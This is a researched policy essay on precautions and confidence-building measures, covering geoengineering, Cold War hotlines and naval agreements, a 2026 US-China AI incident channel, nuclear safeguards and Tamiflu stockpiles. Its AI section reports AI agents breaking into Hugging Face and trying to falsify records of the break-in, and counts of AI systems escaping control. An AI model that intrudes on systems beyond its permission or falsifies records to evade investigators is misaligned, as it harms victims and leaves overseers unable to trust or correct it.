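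Private companies also work on solar geoengineering. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, has raised $75 million to develop its own particles and the equipment to spread them. It hopes to sell the system to governments, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). Such a company need not oppose emissions cuts, but it will find more customers if governments decide the cuts won't be enough. A smaller American company, Make Sunsets, releases sulphur dioxide from balloons and sells "cooling credits". Mexico announced a ban on such experiments in January 2023 after the company launched balloons there without permission. By December 2026 Make Sunsets had 13 months of cash left, according to Kloosterman's *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (2026).

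Funding for geoengineering research totaled about $340 million from 2007 to 2025, and about half of it was public. In 2025 alone, commercial and philanthropic funders provided more than $60 million. Opponents have therefore been more successful at stopping university experiments than at stopping the technology. This is bad even for opponents of geoengineering, because universities usually publish their results, while a company may keep its formula secret.

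Governments still have no binding treaty on solar geoengineering. Parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity adopted what amounts to a moratorium in 2010, with an exception for small controlled studies, and reaffirmed it in 2024. The UN Environment Assembly has considered two resolutions on the subject and adopted neither. African environment ministers backed a non-use agreement in July 2025, and EU governments called for a moratorium on deployment in April 2026. The French Academy of Sciences also opposes research specifically on these methods, partly because it might discourage emissions cuts. Yet in October 2026 more than 250 people attended a three-day summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). The field has become more respectable, though attendees remained divided over money, governance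 and deployment.

### Which version does the evidence support?

The experiments give little support to the claim that ordinary people care less about emissions when they hear about geoengineering. They also don't establish that people care more, since the increases in Germany and in the student game were modest and the larger studies found almost no change. It is still unclear whether governments would respond by weakening their climate policies. A sensible government might reduce mitigation if it had a reliable remedy, but solar geoengineering is far from that, and nobody has shown that any government has weakened its policy because of it.

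The claim about interested parties has the best support. They have an obvious motive, Gingrich made the argument publicly, and the Facebook experiment suggests that the messenger and the framing matter. This justifies precautions but is weak evidence for banning research, because a lobbyist can cite an untested remedy as easily as a tested one. Research might make the argument harder to use by showing the remedy's limits.

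A government can limit the damage to mitigation by setting its emissions targets without counting on future cooling from solar geoengineering, so that a promising experiment is not a reason to relax them. The European Parliament has also asked that public funding for solar geoengineering research not replace research funding for mitigation and adaptation. Neither measure would restrain a private company, which is one reason to regulate outdoor releases regardless of who funds them.

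Adaptation needs fewer precautions of this kind. Interested parties can misuse it too, for instance by arguing that sea walls make emissions cuts unnecessary, but withholding protection to counter that argument would leave people who already face floods and storms exposed.

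## Do crisis hotlines and incident agreements work when relations are bad?

Like sea walls, crisis hotlines protect people from a danger without removing its cause. Washington and Moscow set up the first one in 1963, while both were building more nuclear weapons, and later agreed on rules for their navies and advance notice of missile tests. Diplomats call these confidence-building measures, because they lower the risk of war by accident or misreading without limiting weapons. They are cheap, but governments are most tempted to ignore them when relations are bad, which is also when rivals need them most. This casts doubt on the claim, often made by supporters, that they help whether relations are good or bad.

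### The hotline and the accidents agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, US officials took about 12 hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The following June the two governments agreed to install a direct link, which opened on 30 August 1963. It was a teleprinter, though it is popularly imagined as a red telephone. Each side typed in its own language and the other translated, so leaders had an exact text to study before they replied. Operators tested the line every hour, and engineers later added satellite links, fax and email.

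Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin first used the hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. He and President Johnson exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and US carrier aircraft took off to help it. Soviet forces in the area could have mistaken the flight for an American attack on Egypt, so Johnson told Kosygin what the aircraft were doing.

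President Carter used the hotline in December 1979 to demand that Soviet troops leave Afghanistan. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited them, and the troops stayed for nine years. The hotline worked properly in both 1967 and 1979. It was useful in 1967 because there was a possible misunderstanding to correct, but not in 1979, when the two leaders understood each other and disagreed.

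In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to keep improving its safeguards, such as weapon locks, against accidental or unauthorised launches. Each also promised to tell the other at once about an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, or about unidentified objects on its missile-warning screens, if these could create a risk of nuclear war. Each had to give advance notice of planned missile launches towards the other country.

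The condition about nuclear war left each government to judge its own false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that the report was false. The outside world learned of this only in the 1990s. Relations in 1983 were very poor, and admitting the fault would have revealed a weakness in Soviet defences.

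### Rules for ships and aircraft

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships followed each other closely, and their crews often tried to frighten or obstruct the other side. The destroyer USS Walker collided with two Soviet warships on consecutive days in May 1967. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after flying low past an American carrier.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 set rules for such encounters. Ships had to follow the international collision rules, stay out of the other navy's formations and keep far enough away to avoid an accident. Crews could not aim guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships, shine searchlights at their bridges or fire objects towards them. Pilots could not practise attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. The Soviet negotiators had wanted a fixed minimum distance, but the agreement left distance to the captains'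 judgement.

Captains also received a special set of signals, which they could send by flag, light or radio. A carrier's captain could announce that he was about to launch aircraft, for example, even if nobody on the nearby Soviet ship spoke English. After an incident, the navies exchanged information through their attachés. Officers met privately every year to review the cases, which let each navy complain without starting a public quarrel.

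The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success" in the title of a 1985 article. US Navy officials put the number of incidents at more than 100 a year in the late 1960s and about 40 in the year to June 1983. The fall is encouraging, but the totals depended on which encounters captains reported and how officials classified them.

Other things changed besides the agreement. Relations improved in the early 1970s, and both navies gained experience of operating close together. The US fleet shrank by about two fifths between 1968 and 1983, which meant fewer American ships for Soviet crews to harass, although the Soviet navy was also sending its ships farther from home. Better relations cannot explain the low figure for 1983, because by then the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan and Washington was expanding its nuclear forces. The annual naval reviews had nevertheless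 continued. This makes the agreement the best evidence that a confidence-building measure can survive a period of bad relations.

The US-Soviet incidents-at-sea agreement did less when a government wanted a confrontation. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped the USS Yorktown and USS Caron in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed and the United States said its ships could cross. In April 2016, two years after Russia seized Crimea, a Russian jet flew within about 10 metres of the destroyer USS Donald Cook in the Baltic.

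### Risk-reduction centres and launch notices

Most communication between nuclear powers is routine, and presidents don't need to read it. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, where staff exchange standard messages around the clock. One of the centres' main jobs is to handle missile launch notices. Under a 1988 agreement, each side must tell the other at least 24 hours before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, and give the planned date, launch area and expected landing area.

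Launch notices probably reduce false alarms, but nobody can count the alarms that would have happened without them. Notices can also fail to reach the people who need them. In 1995, Norway told several governments, including Russia's, that it would launch a research rocket, although the 1988 agreement did not cover Norwegian rockets. Russian officials failed to pass the notice on to their radar crews, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. Officers then brought President Yeltsin the case he would use to authorise a nuclear response.

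In 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin agreed to use the centres for messages about cyber incidents also. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the system to send a warning about interference in the US election. Russian operatives had already stolen and released Democratic Party emails. US officials later found no evidence that hackers had changed votes, but it is impossible to know whether the warning helped prevent this.

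### When nobody answers

The United States and China have had a presidential hotline and a maritime safety agreement since 1998. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew of 24 made an emergency landing on the island. Chinese officials did not return the US ambassador's calls for about 12 hours, and China held the crew for 11 days.

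The two defence ministries added a direct line in 2008, but it did not solve the problem. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. Beijing refused, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

Slow decision-making may explain part of the silence in 2001, because a Chinese officer is unlikely to discuss a crisis before senior leaders agree on a position. The refusal in 2023 was deliberate. China had already treated communication as a favour it could withdraw in August 2022, when it cancelled several military talks to punish Washington for a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House.

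Beijing also objects that crisis measures create moral hazard. American officials report that their Chinese counterparts compare the measures to a seat belt for a speeding driver, because US forces might take more risks near China's coast if they expected a quick phone call to resolve any accident. Nobody has shown that US commanders behave this way. But China would rather US patrols stop than become safer, so it has less reason than Washington to answer a hotline call.

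The safety rules that the US and Chinese militaries agreed in 2014 for encounters between them also had mixed results. In October 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of US aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. The number fell after Presidents Biden and Xi met that November. The rules had not changed, so the change in relations is the more likely explanation.

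Suppose a country faces 100 dangerous incidents, 90 in ordinary times and ten in crises. If its rival answers 95 percent of calls in ordinary times and 30 percent in crises, the hotline connects about 89 percent of the time overall but fails in seven of the ten crises. Successful test calls and regular meetings are therefore weak evidence of how a channel will perform in a crisis. The US and Chinese militaries held maritime safety talks in Shanghai on 18–20 November 2026 and a meeting on crisis communication earlier that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Chinese state newspaper presented the Shanghai talks as carrying out an agreement between the two presidents, so the talks depend on the goodwill behind that agreement.

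The hotline between Indian and Pakistani military commanders has a mixed record. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan and did not publicly admit it until two days later. Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately, even though the hotline existed. On 10 May 2025, after four days of fighting, the commanders used the hotline to arrange a ceasefire. Both countries wanted to stop by then, but the hotline helped them do so quickly even though relations were very bad.

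### Europe's rules before the invasion of Ukraine

The Vienna Document, which European states, the United States and Canada last revised in 2011, required governments to exchange information about their armies and announce large exercises. A government had to give 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops, and invite observers if there were 13,000 or more. A government could hold a snap exercise without that notice, because snap exercises were meant to test whether troops were ready.

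These thresholds gave Russia ways around the rules. In 2017 Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise, just under the number at which they would have had to invite observers, while Western governments estimated that far more took part. Russia also relied heavily on snap exercises.

In early February 2022 Russia moved troops into Belarus, about 30,000 by NATO's estimate, for an exercise it said was too small to require notice under the Vienna Document. Ukraine used a procedure in the document to demand an explanation within 48 hours, but Russia did not provide one. Russia said the troops would go home after the exercise ended on 20 February, but on 24 February many of them crossed the border into Ukraine and advanced towards Kyiv.

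The notification rules did nothing to prevent the invasion, and the talk of exercises may have falsely reassured some people. But Western governments did not depend on Russia's statements. They followed the build-up with satellites and other intelligence, and Russia's refusal to explain itself was further evidence of its intentions. Rules like these can reassure neighbours about a genuine exercise, but they should not affect anyone's estimate of what a government will do if it has already decided to lie.

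### Threats, deception and arms limits

Leaders can use a reliable hotline to make threats as easily as to prevent misunderstandings. On 10 June 1967 Kosygin used the hotline to warn Johnson that the Soviet Union might take military action unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria. Johnson moved American ships closer to the Syrian coast, and a ceasefire took effect the same day. The hotline also let both leaders negotiate in private, where it was easier to back down.

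A launch notice can also make an attack safer for the attacker. On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Russia said it had sent Washington an automatic notice 30 minutes earlier, and the Pentagon confirmed a warning shortly before the launch. The notice benefited everyone, since the missile could have carried nuclear warheads, but it also let Russia frighten Ukraine and its allies at less risk to itself. Russia would probably otherwise have launched without notice, which would have been worse.

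Supporters of arms control worry instead that governments will sign these agreements to appear responsible without giving up any weapons. The timing of the Cold War agreements offers little support for this worry. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the naval agreement in May 1972, one day before their first treaty limiting nuclear arms. They signed the agreement on risk-reduction centres three months before a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles, and the centres then carried notices that the missile treaty required. These dates show that neither kind of agreement ruled out the other, but they do not prove that one helped the other, because good relations may have produced both.

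The worry has become more reasonable since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. The two countries had sent each other more than 25,000 notices under it before Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The hotline, the 1971 and 1972 agreements, the risk-reduction centres and the 1988 launch notices have separate terms, so they did not expire with the treaty. Neither did two 1989 agreements, one on notice of major exercises by strategic forces and the other on dangerous military activities such as interfering with command networks. In 2023 both governments said they would continue the launch notices.

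Through these agreements, a government can learn of an upcoming missile launch, but not how many missiles its rival has. On 19 November 2026 the leaders of the United States, Russia and China repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks, according to *APEC Summit* (2026), an account by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A promise of talks is some progress, but it does not replace the inspections and limits of New START.

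### Proposals for AI

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in *AI and International Stability* (2021), looked for military AI measures short of a ban that rivals might accept. They proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons, based on the 1972 naval rules. Countries could, for example, agree how an uncrewed ship should behave when it meets another navy, and mark their autonomous vehicles so that crews would recognise them. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested keeping such systems out of certain areas, sharing methods of testing them, and promising strict human control over nuclear launches.

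Two years later, Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues considered civilian AI in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report on a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley. They listed measures including crisis hotlines, sharing information about incidents, publishing descriptions of models and their limits, marking AI-generated content, joint attempts to find weaknesses, and sharing datasets and tests. Companies could do much of this themselves. The report cited the unanswered call about the Chinese balloon as a warning that hotlines may achieve little without some shared understanding.

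Military drones fit the naval model fairly well, because they are visible and a known armed force usually operates them. Software agents, which carry out tasks on computer networks with little supervision, fit it much less well. The US–China agreement of September 2026 appears to be aimed mainly at software agents.

### The US–China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for incidents involving "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. It also announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American government as saying the next exchange would occur "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as saying it would occur "in November 2026".

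The first exchange had taken place a few days earlier, during the two countries' regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it. Officials planned the second for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month, but there is no public confirmation that it took place.

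Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent later told an interviewer that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. In 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower written commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A spoken agreement is harder to enforce because each side can later remember it differently.

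The channel is still vaguely defined. Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries would use it to alert each other to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had publicly said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

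Experts disagree about what should trigger an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests sending one when an AI agent breaks into websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The threshold matters because smaller incidents are so common. Huxiu's *中美建立AI对话机制背景* (2026) cites a British research group's count of 306 cases of AI systems escaping control in July 2026, about ten a day. Officials who received an alert for each one would soon stop reading them, but letting each side set its own threshold would repeat the weakness of the 1971 agreement.

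Huxiu also repeats a CNN report that in early 2026 a chatbot used by American military analysts wrongly reported that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying nuclear parts to Iran. US forces had begun an operation to board the ship when a senior analyst noticed the mistake. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the case to the new channel. If the report is accurate, careful checking by the Americans prevented the crisis, and the channel would probably not have helped. The analysts could not have warned China of an AI error before they knew about it, and a force planning a surprise boarding would not have asked Beijing about the cargo.

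### What AI incidents lack

When two warships collide, both crews know immediately, but an AI company can take days to learn that its agents have attacked someone. According to OpenAI's report, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, on 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, the Chinese government might have spent a week investigating the attack before the US government knew that an American company had caused it.

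Responsibility is also harder to establish for an AI agent than for a warship or a missile. A warship flies a flag and has a captain, and after the accidental missile launch in 2022, India identified three responsible officers and dismissed them. An AI agent may run on rented servers in a third country, using a model that anyone can download, and it may have acted without orders. Investigators would have to work out from computer records whether the cause was an accident or an attack. According to VOA, the agents at Hugging Face tried to falsify such records. A government could also order an attack and blame it on a rogue agent, and its rival would have few ways to check.

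The navies could enforce the 1972 rules because they commanded their own ships, but private companies run most advanced AI systems. Triolo therefore argues that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. He adds that whether the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information. A photograph of a damaged hull reveals few naval secrets, but the records of an AI break-in could show how capable a model is and which security hole it used, both of which the other government might exploit.

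The closest naval equivalent to a hidden AI agent is a submerged submarine, and the 1972 agreement has no rules for keeping submerged submarines apart. A Soviet submarine collided with the carrier USS Kitty Hawk in 1984, and American and Russian submarines collided twice in the early 1990s. Each navy depended on its submarines staying hidden, so neither wanted to reveal where they were.

Some of the naval methods could still work for AI. Technical staff from both countries could exchange test messages and review past incidents every year, as the naval officers did. Each government could also adopt an equivalent of the ban on simulated attacks by forbidding its companies to run hacking tests on computers that can reach the other country's networks. It could enforce this rule at home without telling its rival anything about its models.

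## Which nuclear precautions created danger or waste?

Crisis hotlines cost little and seldom made a crisis worse. Other American nuclear precautions went less well, although officials defended them as prudent whether or not war came. These were plans for civilian shelters and evacuations, a bomber kept circling over a radar station, locks on nuclear weapons, and funding to help Russia dismantle missiles.

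### Shelters and evacuation

Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, made the best-known case for civil defense in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*. He argued that deterrence might fail, and that a war that killed 20 million Americans would be far less terrible than one that killed 80 million. He saw shelters as insurance in case deterrence failed, and proposed starting with a programme of about $500 million.

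Kahn also thought shelters would strengthen a president's bargaining position. *Rock to Hide Me* (Those Magnificent Men and their Atomic Machines, 2013) quotes an imagined conversation in which a president asks how he can go to war if he will lose almost every city. Kahn answers, "That's not entirely fatal, we've built some spares." Unlike fire insurance, these shelters would also have made an American threat of war more believable.

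Between 1951 and 1953, Congress provided about a tenth of what President Truman requested for civil defense, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout*. But when President Kennedy asked for $207.6 million on top of $104.2 million in July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, Congress quickly agreed. The total was about half of what the country had spent on civil defense in the previous decade, according to Time's *All Out Against Fallout*. Time's *Civil Defense* argued that the ability to survive an attack might deter one.

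Officials used the money mainly to find, mark and stock shelter space in existing buildings. These shelters could protect people from radioactive fallout but not from a nearby explosion. History's *Nuclear Fallout Shelters Were Never Going to Work* cites an estimate that blast shelters would have cost $200 billion. Kennedy also wanted to help schools and hospitals build shelters, but Congress never approved that part of the plan.

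In 1982 the Reagan administration proposed spending $4.2 billion over seven years, mostly on "crisis relocation", which meant moving about two thirds of the population out of probable target areas if war seemed likely. Officials claimed that 80 percent of Americans could then survive. The plan needed several days' warning and depended on small towns to feed and house millions of strangers. Many local governments refused to take part, Congress cut the budget, and the administration dropped the plan in 1985.

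Critics of civil defense objected that a rival might mistake it for preparation to strike. Soviet leaders who saw Americans leaving their cities could conclude that Washington was about to attack, and decide to fire first. Suppose a war would kill 100 million Americans without civil defense and 70 million with it, and that the chance of war is 1 percent a year. Civil defense then lowers expected deaths from 1 million a year to 700,000. That gain disappears if civil defense also raises the chance of war to about 1.43 percent. If it would save only 5 million lives in a war, a rise to about 1.05 percent cancels the gain.

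Nobody has shown that American shelters alarmed Moscow. The Soviet Union had a larger civil defence programme, and in 1978 the CIA concluded that this programme would not encourage Soviet leaders to risk a nuclear war. American supporters of evacuation still cited the Soviet plans as a reason for the United States to prepare its own. This reaction was milder than a first strike, but it meant that in a crisis each government might evacuate its cities because the other had begun to.

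The objection is therefore much stronger against relocation than against basement shelters. A government can stock a basement in peacetime, but it would order an evacuation when its rival was most nervous. The shelters of 1961 offered modest protection but were probably cheap enough to be worthwhile. Few local officials believed the relocation plan would protect people, and carrying it out would have been dangerous.

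### The bomber over Thule

In 1961 the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles, began keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. One of these bombers, a B-52, circled over Thule Air Base in Greenland, according to Nukestrat's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*. Thule had one of three radars for detecting Soviet missiles, and a Soviet attack might have begun by destroying it. If headquarters lost contact with Thule, the B-52's crew could report whether the base was still there.

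The patrol proved useful on 24 November 1961, when SAC headquarters lost its links to all three radar sites at once. A B-52 near Thule confirmed that there had been no attack, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. Engineers had thought the links were independent, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out aboard the patrolling B-52. Six of the seven crew members survived after parachuting out. The empty plane made a U-turn and hit the sea ice about 7.5 miles from the base, according to an official trip report in the National Security Archive's *Thule Crash Cleanup Operations* (1968). The conventional explosives in its four hydrogen bombs detonated and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

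The crash also embarrassed Denmark, which governed Greenland, did not allow nuclear weapons there, and was less than 48 hours from an election. American diplomats falsely claimed the plane had been diverted to Thule.

The political scientist Scott Sagan examined the accident in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) explains that a crash on the base itself could have looked like a Soviet attack, because it would have silenced both the radar and the aircraft whose crew was supposed to explain why the radar had gone silent. Commanders could still have checked the other two radars, so a crash would not necessarily have started a war, but the patrol created the possibility of this particular false alarm.

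Sagan argues that backups help less when one event can disable several of them. If, to use invented figures, the radar link and the patrol each fail independently on one day in 100, both fail on the same day about once in 10,000 days. If there is also a one-in-1,000 chance each day of an event that disables both, they fail together on about 11 days in 10,000. The second safeguard still helps, but joint failures are about eleven times as common as designers who assumed independence would expect.

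High-reliability theorists, including Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley, are more optimistic. Bourrier reviews the Berkeley group's work in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*. Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Sagan's summary of their view, that a well-designed organisation can compensate for human weaknesses and act more rationally than its individual members. The theorists emphasise constant training, backups, and a culture in which junior staff can report mistakes or stop a dangerous operation, but they do not claim that this will prevent every accident. The 1961 communications failure supports them, because a backup resolved a false alarm within minutes.

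Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) think the two schools have talked past each other, partly because they confused reliability with safety. The Thule patrol shows the difference. It was reliable because it always had an aircraft in position, but this meant that hydrogen bombs were always flying near the radar.

Sagan (2004) later applied his argument to guards at American nuclear sites in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. He argued that a larger force might provide less security, for example because each extra guard is another person who could help a thief. Bunn replied in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that this shows a need to think carefully about numbers, not that additional guards bring no benefit. Bunn is right, and by the same reasoning the patrol's crash does not show that watching Thule was a mistake.

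SAC's mistake was to watch the Thule radar base with a plane carrying nuclear bombs. Some senior defense officials had wanted to end the armed flights for years, according to Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents "Simply a Fact of Life"* (2013). Another B-52 had collided with a tanker over Palomares, Spain, in 1966, and its four bombs fell. SAC ordered the weapons off its airborne bombers the day after the Thule crash. It still flew a monitoring mission in 1969, without bombs and outside Greenland's airspace, so unarmed flights could have provided most of the benefit with much less danger from the start.

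### Locks on the weapons

American leaders wanted nuclear weapons that would always work when a president ordered their use and would never go off otherwise. These goals can conflict, as Sagan discusses in a passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters a code. It makes unauthorised use harder, but it also prevents an officer from firing if he or she cannot get the code after an attack on Washington.

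In 1960 members of Congress visiting NATO bases found allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a lone American sentry. Kennedy decided in June 1962 to put locks on the weapons assigned to NATO, and asked for about $23 million to begin. The locks dealt with a real weakness but were adopted slowly. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found that some shorter-range weapons still had none.

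Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, asserted in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that Strategic Air Command had evaded civilian control of the Minuteman missiles in its underground silos in the United States by setting their unlocking codes to zeros. Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, had believed the locks worked and was shocked when Blair told him. But in 2014 the Air Force told Congress that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

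Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 manual told crews to keep the eight code dials at 00000000 under normal conditions. That year's launch checklist had no step for entering another code, and crews only had to turn a switch. This suggests that the zeros were not just a resting position that crews changed before a launch. The 1978 checklist added a step for entering an unlock code, which crews would receive with the launch order.

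SAC's official history for 1977 explains that the command made the change because it wanted to let one of the two officers on duty sleep, and so needed another way to prevent an unauthorised launch. It decided to remove the code from the launch control centres. This implies that the code had been inside them until then, which matters more than whether it was all zeros, because a lock gives little protection against people who have its code. The Air Force's denial could still be literally true, since no crew has ever enabled its missiles for a real attack.

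Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, argues that Blair confused permissive action links with other systems that control the use of weapons. The correction is useful because we can infer little about the locks on bombs in Europe from evidence about Minuteman launch equipment, but it does not explain why the crews had the code.

Minuteman crews had other safeguards. Two officers had to turn their keys together, and crews in other centres could block a launch. There is no known case of a crew trying to launch without orders. The harm was that McNamara and other civilian leaders thought they had protection they lacked, so they had no reason to demand it.

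### Paying Russia to disarm

When the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials feared that its successor states could not afford to guard or dismantle its weapons. Congress created the Cooperative Threat Reduction program in 1991 to pay for some of this work, and appropriated $4.7 billion for it through fiscal year 2002. Supporters argued that every destroyed missile would make Americans safer, however relations with Russia turned out.

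By 2013 the programme's tally included more than 7,600 deactivated strategic warheads, about 500 missile silos and about 490 submarine launch tubes. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had given up all the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory by the end of 1996. The United States cannot take credit for all of this, because arms treaties already required many of the cuts and "deactivated" does not always mean dismantled. But the three countries might have moved more slowly without American money, and Russia had little of its own to spend.

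One of the programme's projects was a plant at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. Russia asked for help disposing of 30,000 tonnes of heptyl, a toxic fuel from its missiles. In 1995 the Pentagon hired a contractor to build equipment that would turn the heptyl into commercial chemicals. In early 2002, with the plant almost finished, Russian officials admitted that their space programme had used most of the fuel.

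The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002) found that the United States had spent $95.5 million on this plant and on designs for another to process the oxidiser burned with the fuel. Guarding and maintaining the unused plant cost more than $197,000 a month. The United States had spent another $41.7 million on transport and storage equipment, which did help to remove fuel from missiles.

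No agreement required Russia to deliver any fuel. The Pentagon had signed its 1993 agreement with Russia's Committee for Defense Industries, and the Russian space agency took it over in 2000. But the defence ministry owned the fuel and was selling it for launches. American inspectors had no right to count what was in the ministry's tanks. They checked the serial numbers of shipping containers and relied on Russian officials to tell them what was inside.

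The Americans also had a warning in December 1992, when Russian officials said they planned to use about 3,000 tonnes of the fuel for space launches. Russia had stopped making new fuel by 1995, and its rockets burned about 12,500 tonnes between then and June 2002, not counting engine tests. Yet the Pentagon's annual project plans never listed other uses of the fuel as a risk.

A second project, a plant for burning solid-fuel rocket motors, failed after local opposition in Russia. *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005), by the congressional auditor GAO, put the combined loss from the two projects at almost $200 million, or about 4 percent of the $4.7 billion. That seems tolerable given the weapons eliminated. Most of the loss was financial, because the fuel was still removed from storage, as the US government had wanted.

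After the audit, Russia agreed to binding commitments on how it would use American help, and GAO found that the Pentagon's management had improved. Congress continued to fund the programme, authorising $508.2 million in the 2012 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*.

### Different failures, different remedies

| Precaution | Cause of failure | A safer or cheaper version |
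|---|---|---|
| Crisis relocation | A rival's possible reaction | Shelters stocked in peacetime |
| Thule patrol | Interaction between safeguards | An unarmed aircraft outside the base's airspace |
| Minuteman codes | Adoption in form only | A code kept outside the launch centre |
| Krasnoyarsk plant | Dependence on a partner's promise | A contract with the fuel's owner and a right to count the fuel |

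Relocation and the Thule patrol were the more serious cases because either could have made nuclear war more likely. The danger from relocation remained hypothetical, but a burning bomber crashed a few miles from the Thule radar. The Krasnoyarsk project wasted money, but the government could afford the loss and learned to write better agreements.

As the Minuteman codes show, a planner making the usual no-regrets calculation can count every drawback, list every scenario, allow for a rival's reaction and compare the alternatives, and still wrongly assume that the organisation in charge will carry out the measure. SAC had a reason not to do so, since it cared more about being able to fire than about preventing an unauthorised launch. McNamara could have discovered the problem by sending someone to watch a crew rehearse a launch and ask where the code came from.

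## Were Tamiflu stockpiles and 2009 flu vaccine purchases worth the money?

A drug for pandemic flu can't be tested in advance on the virus it is meant to treat, because that virus doesn't exist yet. From 2005 many governments bought large stocks of Tamiflu, the Swiss company Roche's brand of the antiviral drug oseltamivir. In 2009 several also ordered enough vaccine for most or all of their people. Officials defended both purchases as insurance, but nobody had shown that Tamiflu would save lives, and the vaccine orders were hard to cancel when the pandemic turned out to be mild.

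### Why governments bought Tamiflu

A flu pandemic begins when a new virus spreads around the world and most people have no immunity to it. Manufacturers need several months to produce a matching vaccine, so governments wanted something to use in the meantime. In the early 2000s a bird flu virus, H5N1, was infecting people in Asia and killing more than half of known patients. Tamiflu blocks an enzyme that new virus particles need to leave an infected cell. Patients can swallow it, but they have to inhale its main rival, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK)'s Relenza.

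In 2004 the World Health Organization (WHO) advised that antiviral drugs such as Tamiflu could reduce complications, hospital admissions and possibly deaths, but the evidence came only from seasonal flu. In February 2005 British ministers agreed to buy enough Tamiflu for a quarter of the population, without a business case because the matter seemed urgent, according to the National Audit Office's *Access to clinical trial information and the stockpiling of Tamiflu* (2013).

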